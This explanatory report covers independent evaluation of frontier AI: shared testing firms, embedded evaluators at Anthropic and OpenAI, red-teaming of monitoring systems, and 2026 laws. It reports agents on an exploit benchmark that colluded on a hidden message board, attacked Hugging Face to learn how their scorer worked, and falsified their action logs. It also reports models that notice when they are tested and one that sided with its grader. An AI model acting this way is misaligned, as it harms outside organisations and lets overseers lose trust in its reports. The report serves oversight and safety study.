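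Irregular argued that the cases were "not materially separate incidents" because they came from a single evaluation scenario, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." Mexico Business News reports that Anthropic's three models were each working on a different exercise, which appears to conflict with Irregular's claim of a single scenario.

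Both counts are useful. An engineer repairing the test environment has one fault to fix, but there were about eight victims, judging by the companies' statements and assuming that no organisation appears twice. Constantin argues that the affair is more about managing suppliers than about what models can do. But the supplier's mistake doesn't explain why some models stopped and others carried on.

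### When several developers share a supplier

An invented example shows how sharing a testing firm changes the risk. Suppose four developers each hire a different firm, and each firm has a 5% chance of a serious containment fault in a given year. The chance that at least one developer is affected is about 19%, and the chance that all four are is only 1 in 160,000. If all four hire the same firm and a fault there affects every client, the chance that at least one is affected falls to 5%, but the chance that all four are rises to 5%. The average number of developers affected is the same in both cases, but with a shared firm, any fault affects all four at once.

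A test that gives wrong results could be worse than one whose containment fails. Irregular's containment mistake left victims and records of internet traffic. If a widely used test missed a dangerous ability, nobody outside would be harmed until after release. Four system cards might each report a reassuring result based on the same error, and readers could mistake them for four independent confirmations.

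Sharing also has an advantage, because what one client discovers can protect the others. Anthropic's review apparently led to warnings for the other clients, and a single repair to the test environment fixed it for all of them. An Irregular spokesperson told reporters in September that the firm had resolved all known issues on its side "weeks ago", according to ETV Bharat.

The public had to wait for each client to disclose what had happened, and fifty days passed between Anthropic's disclosure and Google's. In August, Irregular discussed the disclosures that were already public, and it confirmed Google's involvement only after Google had. If its contract with Google resembled the one OpenAI has published, Irregular would have needed permission to reveal what an unreleased model had done. A testing firm in that position knows about a danger that concerns several companies and their victims,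 but each client controls the disclosure of part of that information.

In early August, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) wrote in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knew about the breaches only because the companies chose to disclose them. They want licensed outside verifiers. Google's case supports their complaint, since reporters had to uncover it. But Irregular was already an outside tester, and it missed the breaches for weeks. A licence would have helped only if it came with a duty to monitor the tests and a right or duty to report accidents without the client's approval.

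OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with Irregular, perhaps because they were satisfied with its repairs or because they had few alternatives. An AI executive quoted by Antena 3 considers Irregular one of a handful of organisations with the skills for such tests, alongside METR and Apollo Research. That scarcity gives a testing firm some bargaining power, but there are so few developers to sell to that losing one would hurt its business.

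### Researchers without a contract

Academics, journalists and hobbyists also test AI systems, without asking the developer. They can look into problems the developer would rather not pay anyone to examine. But they normally work on released products, so the public is already exposed to most of the flaws they find.

Researchers without a contract also lack the exemption from account bans that OpenAI gave the British government's testers. A researcher who attacks a system's safeguards from an ordinary account may look like a criminal to the company monitoring its users. Losing the account can end a project, and fear of a lawsuit may deter researchers from starting.

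Shayne Longpre and many of the researchers who later worked on FLARE-AI proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Developers would promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow rules for responsible disclosure (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for that research (a technical safe harbour). To keep developers from choosing only friendly researchers, a university or another trusted body could decide who qualifies, and researchers who lost access could appeal.

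Criminals might call themselves researchers to claim the protection of a safe harbour. Requiring researchers to register in advance would make that harder, but it would also tell the developer who was testing, and some outside tests need to stay secret. An independent body could hold the names and reveal them only in a dispute. A safe harbour would still protect only looking for flaws and publishing the findings. It wouldn't give anyone access before release or make a developer fix anything.

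### Reporting a flaw to more than one company

A researcher who has found a flaw still has to get the report to someone who can fix it. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting such flaws. Between June and August 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people at AI developers and 14 academics. Some testers tried the form with real flaws they had found earlier.

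People who report flaws wanted a short form, while people who receive the reports wanted enough detail to act on. FLARE-AI therefore asks a few questions to classify the flaw, then shows only the further questions that apply. The form has between 17 and 30 fields, six of them required. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to several developers, coordinating bodies and public databases at once.

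Sending a report to several recipients matters because the same flaw often affects models from different companies. Eight of the 12 existing systems surveyed shared or coordinated reports with other organisations, but reporters still often had to fill in several forms. The rules about what qualifies can also be confusing. Google, for instance, defined four kinds of attack through a model's instructions but accepted only three of them in its vulnerability programme. Only one of the 12 systems gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, even though a researcher who keeps such material as evidence could be breaking the law.

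FLARE-AI had help from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so reports are more likely to reach people who will read them. The survey compared what the forms ask for and what their operators promise to do with the answers. It didn't measure how many reports led to a fix, and developers can still ignore reports sent through a better form.

### Counting evaluations instead of repairs

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel and colleagues (2025) compared what developers and outsiders publish about social effects such as bias, harmful content, privacy, environmental impact and working conditions. They examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 183 sources of evaluations published after release, and interviewed developers.

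The developers' reports were often thin, and had become less informative over time on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But they couldn't cover every subject, because only a developer knows for certain where its training data came from or what the training cost. In the interviews, developers indicated that they often gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

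The study is useful evidence that outsiders ask questions developers neglect, at least in public. It measures which subjects published evaluations cover and how thoroughly. It would therefore record a gap where a developer had tested for bias and fixed what it found without publishing. It would also record excellent coverage of a flaw that outsiders had described in 50 careful papers, even if no developer ever repaired it. Social effects also differ from the security flaws that red teams usually look for, so the balance between insiders and outsiders could be different for security flaws.

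To learn whether reported flaws were fixed, researchers would have to test for each one again in later versions of the model. Standard reports like FLARE-AI's could make that easier if developers told outsiders which reports they had acted on.

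## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An outsider who tests a finished model can't see how its developer uses it inside the company, where models now write code, run experiments and help train other models. In March 2026 Anthropic let a researcher from the non-profit METR attack some of its internal systems for three weeks. OpenAI let in two small teams in July and August. The outsiders found weaknesses that the companies' own staff had missed. By September the heads of both companies were promising outsiders something close to an employee's access, but the agreements OpenAI then signed offered less.

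### What an outsider gains by moving in

Most outside evaluators reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send it requests and read its answers over the internet. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's unedited reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published summary.

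About two weeks after that summary appeared, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had found one another through a shared service inside OpenAI. An evaluator sending requests from outside couldn't have examined that service and probably had no reason to know it existed.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the institute GovAI, proposes giving embedded evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior researchers on model alignment. Evaluators could then compare the company's systems, what its staff say and its internal documents. For example, a policy may require someone to review every alarm, the alarm records may show that nobody did, and an engineer may be able to explain why.

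Evaluators on site can test the monitoring system the company uses, rather than a copy built for outsiders, which may be out of date. They can also examine checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3, which mentioned the possibility of being tested in 2% of cases at the start of one stage of training and in over 20% later. A model may stop writing such thoughts down before training ends, in which case someone who tested only the finished version would find nothing unusual.

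Moving evaluators into the office can also protect a developer's secrets, since evaluators can work on a company laptop in a locked room instead of connecting over the internet. But they may overhear conversations or see projects unrelated to the test. Charnock and colleagues suggest escorts, activity logs and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. Similarly, some US bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have supervised.

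### Three weeks at Anthropic

METR's David Rein red-teamed part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access, and its staff answered his questions throughout. He found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since repaired. Charnock and colleagues add that one repair took less than a day.

Speed like this is easier when the tester sits near the engineers, as the US Air Force had found with its own testers. But METR's public account describes no formal procedure for what would happen if Anthropic refused to fix a weakness. Rein could report one, but Anthropic decided what to do about it.

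His 26-page report went to Anthropic, and some of his METR colleagues saw a redacted version. The public got a short post in March and more detail in May, when METR included the findings in a larger report on four developers. The developers let METR publish it without their approval, according to Charnock and colleagues, so METR controlled its conclusions. But METR left out some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers can't tell exactly where evidence is missing.

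The exercise also tested an argument Anthropic had made in its published report on the danger of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. The report described many of the protections Rein attacked. METR had published a review of it on 12 March, two weeks before announcing his results. After the exercise, METR judged that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the report's major claims.

METR could thus accept Anthropic's main claims while showing that some of the protections behind them had flaws. A simple pass or fail would have hidden one of these findings, making either the protections look sounder than they were or the danger look greater than METR believed it to be. The judgement still rests on three weeks that one person spent examining part of the system.

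### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's first embedded evaluators arrived during a crisis. In early July, OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to break into software and retrieve a piece of data as proof of success. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a very persistent model that it used only internally.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents that OpenAI meant to work alone came to share a message board. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of these agents set up a message board that others could find. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

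The agents divided up the work of deceiving the program that scored them. They came to believe that Hugging Face's systems held clues to how the scorer worked, and on 11 July they began attacking the company. About 700 agents took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and were less interested in stealing answers.

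Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, because they wrongly expected the scorer to read those records. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained falsified entries. The falsified entries they found were all small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators couldn't rule out better forgeries. Anyone investigating such an incident therefore has to check whether the agents have altered their records.

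### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. On 29 July, they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, such as how the agents had reasoned and whether they had hidden their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the benchmark's design had contributed to the misbehaviour.

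The agreement excluded questions that an outsider might consider more important: how training had produced the behaviour, whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned repairs were adequate. It also excluded a later episode in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to The Decoder, METR had said that a full investigation, including an examination of the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

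OpenAI invited the team for two days, then invited them back twice, for two days each time, after they raised problems with the data. On the first two visits they had about 285 agent records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records from a broader search, some of which the team already had. They learned only then that a word they had taken for a project's name was the name of an agent, and that this agent had organised much of the cheating. If they had stopped after two days, they would have published a less accurate account.

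Three people couldn't read roughly 1,300 very long records in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Those agents made mistakes that the team didn't notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They couldn't question the persistent internal model because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers.

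METR accepted no payment, though the team used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. For example, it limited the public report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. The team kept one useful protection by including a statement at the front of the report on whether OpenAI had made any important undisclosed redactions. The team judged that it had not.

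OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the team made changes in response. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The footnote is evidence that even a tester who refuses a fee can feel pressure to protect future access.

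In a separate, overlapping exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had a researcher at OpenAI testing how well the company monitored its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story, reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses. They worked under escort, on devices that never left the building.

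| | Anthropic, March | OpenAI, Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI, monitoring exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One from METR | Two from METR, one from Redwood | One from each |
| Time | Three weeks | Six days over three visits | During a three-week period |
| Access | Part of the monitoring and security systems, and staff | Agents' records and messages, and nine researchers, but no direct access to infrastructure | Code, documents and some technical staff |
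| Payment | METR's policy is to take none | None, but about $400,000 of free model use | METR's policy is to take none |
| Private report | 26 pages | Yes, with more excerpts than the public one | 61 pages |
| Public report | Short post, more detail two months later | Detailed report | Broad summary |
| Repairs | Some made, one within a day | Outside the scope | All flaws in production safeguards patched, says OpenAI |

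METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states its policy on payment and acknowledges free access from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The last column of the table has two gaps. METR and Redwood hadn't verified OpenAI's patches when they published their summary in October. They also couldn't disclose where OpenAI had redacted the summary, so its readers had less protection than readers of the Hugging Face report. Both organisations said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

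### The September pledges and Accenture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September calling for slower development of the most powerful models. He also wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, he promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks in the office, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic could redact secrets, such as legally privileged or commercially sensitive material, but it couldn't remove a finding for being unfavourable.

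OpenAI's Sam Altman similarly pledged to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. According to Charnock and colleagues, only Amodei explicitly pledged an ongoing arrangement.

Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic then partnered with Accenture, a consulting firm, to create a full-service evaluation practice. They cite the arrangement as an example of evaluation that a developer commissions and pays for. They warn that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the independence of the evaluations Anthropic and OpenAI promised.

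METR can spare only a few people for each visit, and a large consultancy could relieve this shortage of evaluators. But a consultancy may have or want other business with the developer. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators have no significant commercial ties to the companies they assess and accept no payment that depends on the result. A long-term partnership with the developer would be hard to reconcile with the first condition, even if the individual assessors were scrupulous.

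### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. It gave them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the work also supports its commitments under the White House accord.

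| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
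| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo has the most detailed terms, which the commentator thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months and examine four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't answer.

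OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. These terms are better than the ones METR and Redwood had in the summer. OpenAI could then redact almost anything non-public from the Hugging Face report, and the monitoring summary could not be marked to show where it had been cut. OpenAI can still refuse to give Apollo information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

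Transluce's task matters because a developer's own tests may miss the problems they are meant to detect. Charnock and colleagues describe an experimental Anthropic model that readily joined a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, although the company's automated alignment tests had found no severe problem with it. Transluce has six weeks to look for similar gaps at OpenAI. The two organisations plan a further period of about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

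METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. OpenAI acknowledged that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had asked for. The two had also agreed in principle on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring but hadn't settled its scope.

Goodfire's position is closest to that of an ordinary contractor. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, though it may keep in mind that OpenAI could make another offer.

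METR has a policy of not accepting a fee. OpenAI generally offers to pay its outside assessors, and it is supplying Apollo and Transluce with the tools and computing they need.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves individual members of the assessors' teams and gives each organisation different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Vetting people who will handle company secrets is reasonable, and international nuclear inspectors also need the consent of the country they inspect. But a veto over individuals could also keep out a known critic. If OpenAI published the number of people it rejects and the general reasons, it would be harder to exclude critics unnoticed.

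According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. He also notes that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal messages. He still welcomes the agreements because the partners are credible and the questions are worth asking. His assessment seems fair, since the four teams will see evidence that outsiders couldn't get through an API but won't have what Altman promised. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the second should show whether it still intends to keep that promise.

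### Three dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them say they were dismissed over their contacts with outside evaluators, while OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. According to thezvi, the three had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* reports that they were dismissed for passing confidential information to METR.

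These accounts may all describe the same events. A company has to be able to punish employees who leak trade secrets, and outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI was right without knowing what the three disclosed. But the case shows a difficulty with embedded evaluation. If a company invites evaluators in to learn things that aren't public, its employees need to know which of those things they may share with the evaluators.

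One of the three, Mikita Balesni, described evaluators bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week there. Altman had already promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He wrote that nobody had a good answer. All three later criticised the November agreements, saying the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

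The Hugging Face investigation depended heavily on conversations with staff. The team spoke in some depth to nine researchers, who explained, among other things, how OpenAI had assembled the records. Several told the team that the models involved had been making unauthorised message boards since at least May, which suggested that the incident might be part of a wider pattern. The team hadn't been asked to investigate that, and the records they received covered only July.

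Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can report what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects readers from rumours and employees from careless quotation. It also gives OpenAI influence over this evidence, which would be most valuable when it contradicted the official account.

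Fear could have a larger effect than any clause in a contract. Suppose ten employees know about a serious flaw, and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. If the evaluator can talk to all ten, the chance that at least one will bring it up is 89%. If the company lets the evaluator talk to only three of them, it falls to 49%. Now suppose that a few dismissals make everyone more careful, so that each person's chance drops to 5%. With three people to talk to, the evaluator would hear about the flaw only 14% of the time. (The sums assume that employees decide separately, whereas real colleagues influence one another.)

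Charnock and colleagues recognise that employees may censor themselves around evaluators, or move sensitive discussions to places evaluators can't access. They recommend that agreements preserve the right to report wrongdoing and protect evaluators from retaliation. Employees need a similar assurance. A developer could give them a written list of subjects they may discuss with a named evaluator, and promise not to punish anyone who keeps to it. OpenAI's safety staff have answered to the research division since July, which makes having someone outside that division to talk to more valuable to them.

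### How long to stay, what to publish, whom to tell

A developer that wants embedded evaluators has to decide how long they will stay. Charnock and colleagues compare a fixed visit, a visit that lasts until the evaluators have answered their questions, and a permanent presence. Fixed visits are easy to plan, but evaluators may run out of time or ignore an unexpected clue because the deadline is near. Open-ended visits avoid this time pressure, but the developer and evaluators may disagree about when the work is finished. Charnock and colleagues prefer a permanent presence, as at US nuclear plants, where the regulator stations at least two inspectors at every plant.

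A permanent team has a greater advantage over periodic visits when problems are short-lived. If a weakness exists for nine weeks before engineers happen to remove it, one three-week visit a year would overlap with it about 23% of the time, and four evenly spaced visits would do so about 92% of the time. For slow-moving problems, then, quarterly visits are nearly as likely as a permanent team to coincide with the weakness. But the agents' activity before and during the Hugging Face attack lasted about five days, and four visits a year would have coincided with it only 29% of the time. A permanent team would have been present, although it might still have failed to notice.

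Another danger is that evaluators who stay for years may grow friendly with the people they assess. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, or having colleagues who don't work at the developer review their findings. Rotation is difficult because each new evaluator must learn the company's systems, and few people are qualified to do the job.

Where a permanent team isn't yet possible, a developer that decides when evaluators visit may invite them when it expects good news. Reviews could instead follow a fixed schedule, or take place after serious incidents and large increases in a model's abilities, but often only the developer would know that these had happened. Surprise inspections, which are common in food safety, would show how the company normally works, but they would be awkward to arrange where visitors need vetting, escorts and special laptops.

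Disclosure can range from silence to a detailed report. Announcing only that a review took place could mislead readers into thinking the company passed. Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports at least every three months. The evaluators would control the text, the developer could redact only narrow categories of sensitive information, and the report would state whether any redaction affected its conclusions. The developer would publish which recommendations it accepted and when it expected to carry them out, much as a European bank must do for its supervisor.

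The paper also discusses an exit clause that would let a developer stop publication of the findings as long as the public learned that a review had taken place. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the reports that outsiders most need. The paper's final recommendations don't include it.

Developers have reason to worry that an embedded evaluator's private report could be used as evidence against them in court. In a case the paper cites, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. If evaluation stays voluntary, companies that refuse it will have fewer such reports for a court to demand.

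Evaluators also need someone to turn to if the developer ignores a serious finding. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators first inform a named senior employee responsible for safety, who must oversee the response. Unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In extreme cases, evaluators would write to a government agency, though Charnock and colleagues see this step as a later addition because it could discourage companies from volunteering.

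Each step depends on how much power the recipient of the warning has, and neither Anthropic's trustees nor the American and British testing institutes can order a fix.

### Whose questions get answered

Kalkar and colleagues accept that outsiders need access, but object to the trend towards treating independent evaluators as guests inside frontier companies. They think this gives evaluation a narrow purpose centred on the developer. The developer decides whom to invite, and the guests study catastrophic risks from its models. Hospitals, employers and other organisations that use those models, and the people affected by them, have different questions.

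An employer might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants. Kalkar and colleagues think only the second use may need an independent evaluation, which would have to examine the whole hiring process. A team at OpenAI's offices could spend a year studying how the model behaves in training without learning whether it treats applicants fairly. A good result from that study shouldn't reassure applicants, because a finding about one use of a system may not hold for another.

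Supporters of embedding can answer that some dangers arise before any customer is involved. Nobody studying job applications would have found the agents' message board. Charnock and colleagues also call their three subjects (monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, and alignment) a minimum, and want embedded evaluators to cover more over time.

The two kinds of evaluation could coexist if there were enough evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues admit that evaluation organisations may have to take staff away from pre-release testing or research to work inside the developers. The developers can offer unreleased models, free computing and interesting problems, which a hospital or a group of job applicants can't match. Unless somebody else pays for the work those groups need, the few evaluators available will probably choose to work with the developers.

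## Laws and standards that define an independent AI evaluator

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of the terms for the evaluators they gave access to in 2026. Lawmakers and evaluators have begun to write their own terms for who must be tested, who may do the testing and what obligations developers have to the testers. By December, the European Union, Illinois and California had enacted rules, a bill was before Congress, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Most of these texts still let a developer choose and pay its evaluator, as factories in Gujarat once did with their auditors.

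### Europe's code of practice

In Europe, the duty to use outside evaluators comes from a 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks). Signing is voluntary, but Brundage and colleagues explain that a company that signs and follows the code is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Many developers had signed by January 2026, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

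Appendix 3.5 of the code requires signatories to have qualified outsiders test a model for systemic risks, such as help with weapons or a loss of human control, in addition to running their own tests. A signatory can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process, or if the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

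The first exception reserves scarce testers for models that are new in some important way, but the developer makes the comparison itself, as Google did when it reused older results for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The second keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release, but it also gives a developer that dislikes outside testing little reason to help the profession grow.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes audits of AI developers, interprets the code as requiring signatories to make sure evaluators get adequate access, information and time. The code doesn't say how much is adequate, and how much evaluators get could change what they find. In one scenario that Apollo Research tested on an experimental version of OpenAI's o3, a model saved late in training sided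 with its grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine training runs as well as finished models.

The AI Act applies whether or not a company has signed the code, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026. Under the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model, and can fine a developer that refuses.

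### Illinois, California and a bill in Congress

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American law in this group to require developers to use outside auditors. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary.

Illinois requires the auditor to be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but Kalkar and colleagues found that the state names no body to decide who qualifies. Financial independence is hard to interpret because a developer that commissions an audit normally pays for it. The term could mean that the auditor owns no shares in the company, or that no single client provides too much of the auditor's income. Unless the state defines it, developers and auditors will choose the meaning themselves, at least until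 someone challenges them in court.

In September 2026, California regulated AI evaluators without requiring anyone to hire them. Under SB 813, a group can apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as an independent verification organisation (IVO), an expert body that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. The group must show "expertise, independence, and documented methods". Groups that want to act as IVOs need the designation by 2028. Under the companion law, AB 1405, AI auditors must register with the state by 2029.

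Designation could help customers distinguish serious evaluators from consultants who only work through a checklist. But evaluation in California is voluntary, so a developer with something to hide can avoid it. European supervisors also check testers' qualifications, and a bank selected for testing can't decline.

In May, Connecticut launched a pilot with up to five approved independent verification organizations (IVOs). A company that passes an IVO's checks can use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil lawsuits. This incentive should attract customers, but it also gives them a reason to look for the most lenient IVO.

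Members of both parties in Congress introduced the FRONTIER AI Act in July. The bill would require very large frontier developers to undergo an assessment every six months, and the assessors would need a licence from the Commerce Department. They would use standards from CAISI, the government's testing centre, to check that the developer was reducing catastrophic risks.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, has a similar timetable. It would also override some state laws on AI and shield evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. The shield would protect an evaluator sued by a developer over a harsh report, as well as one whose careless approval preceded an accident.

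In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the FRONTIER AI Act as introduced but not passed. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors have only weeks left to pass the bill before it expires and they have to reintroduce it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to review compliance. The accord is not legally binding, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure.

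The accord has the earliest deadline of the American texts. Its signatories agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before the first Illinois audits can begin. OpenAI links its November agreements with four assessors to the accord, although none of the four projects is a general audit of the company.

Kalkar and colleagues fear that the accord will weaken independent verification, and compare such arrangements with the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Under the accord, each company similarly picks its own auditor, which is the accord's weakest point. The comparison is less apt in that investors relied directly on credit ratings, while few customers yet choose an AI model by its audit.

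### The five sets of rules compared

The table combines the two California laws because they work together. A dash means that neither Kalkar and colleagues nor MINT Research describes a rule on that point.

| | EU code | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER AI Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In use, signing voluntary | Law, audits from 2028 | Law, designation by 2028 and registration by 2029 | Bill, expires on 3 January 2027 unless passed | Signed, voluntary |
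| Who must be tested | Signatories, for models with systemic risk | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, yearly | Nobody | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | The six signatories |
| Who chooses and pays | Developer chooses | Developer commissions the audit | Anyone who wants an evaluation | Evaluator needs a federal licence | Developer hires |
| Test of independence | Evaluator must be independent and qualified | "Financially independent" and "competent" | Applicant must demonstrate independence | Part of licensing | Auditor must be external |
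| Access | Adequate access, information and time | — | None owed | — | Up to the company |
| Who sees the report | EU's AI Office | Public gets a summary | — | — | — |
| Power to compel a repair | European Commission, under the AI Act | — | — | — | None |

The bottom row has the fewest entries. The American texts seem to cover who may evaluate in much more detail than what happens afterwards, though a short summary of a law can leave out a power that the law contains. A published summary of an evaluation may shame a developer into fixing a flaw if it is detailed enough for readers to recognise the flaw.

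Anthropic has proposed a draft federal bill that would let the government intervene only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, and be severe enough to kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent would probably not have met this high threshold.

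Kalkar and colleagues propose a middle course in which the evaluator would only supply evidence, and a regulator or court would decide on the consequences. For each serious deficiency, the evaluator would state what evidence would show that the developer had fixed it. The same evaluator would then retest, including for new problems caused by the fix, and anything unresolved would stay visible in the record. The European bank rules have no such outside retest.

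### Checking a promise or attacking a model

MINT Research describes the Illinois audits as compliance audits, which check whether a company did what its rules required. A red team tests what an adversary could make the model do, so a developer can pass one and fail the other.

Suppose a developer's safety policy promises three tests before each release and a report to the board. An auditor confirms that staff ran all three tests and that the board read the report, so the company complied. A red team then gets the same model to help with a kind of cyberattack that the tests didn't cover. Both findings are correct. At another company, a red team might find nothing serious in three weeks of testing a model, while an auditor finds that managers skipped a promised test.

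The value of a compliance audit depends on the quality of the company's policy. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers' safety policies often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about how well their protections work, which leaves an auditor little to verify. Stelling and colleagues also gave such policies low scores. If the law requires only that companies keep their promises, cautious legal departments will advise them to promise less.

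An auditor can ask more of a company than it promised if an outside standard requires it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover both the company's claims and its performance against regulations and good industry practice. They also warn that standard procedures can't replace loosely structured red teaming, which is better at finding kinds of failure nobody has listed.

Of the five sets of rules, the European code most clearly requires outsiders to test the model itself. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, assessors would verify that a developer was reducing catastrophic risks. That could mean attacking the developer's safeguards or just reading its documents, depending on the standards CAISI wrote. The Illinois law covers assessments of catastrophic risk, so auditors will at least have to examine how a developer tested for such risks.

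### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

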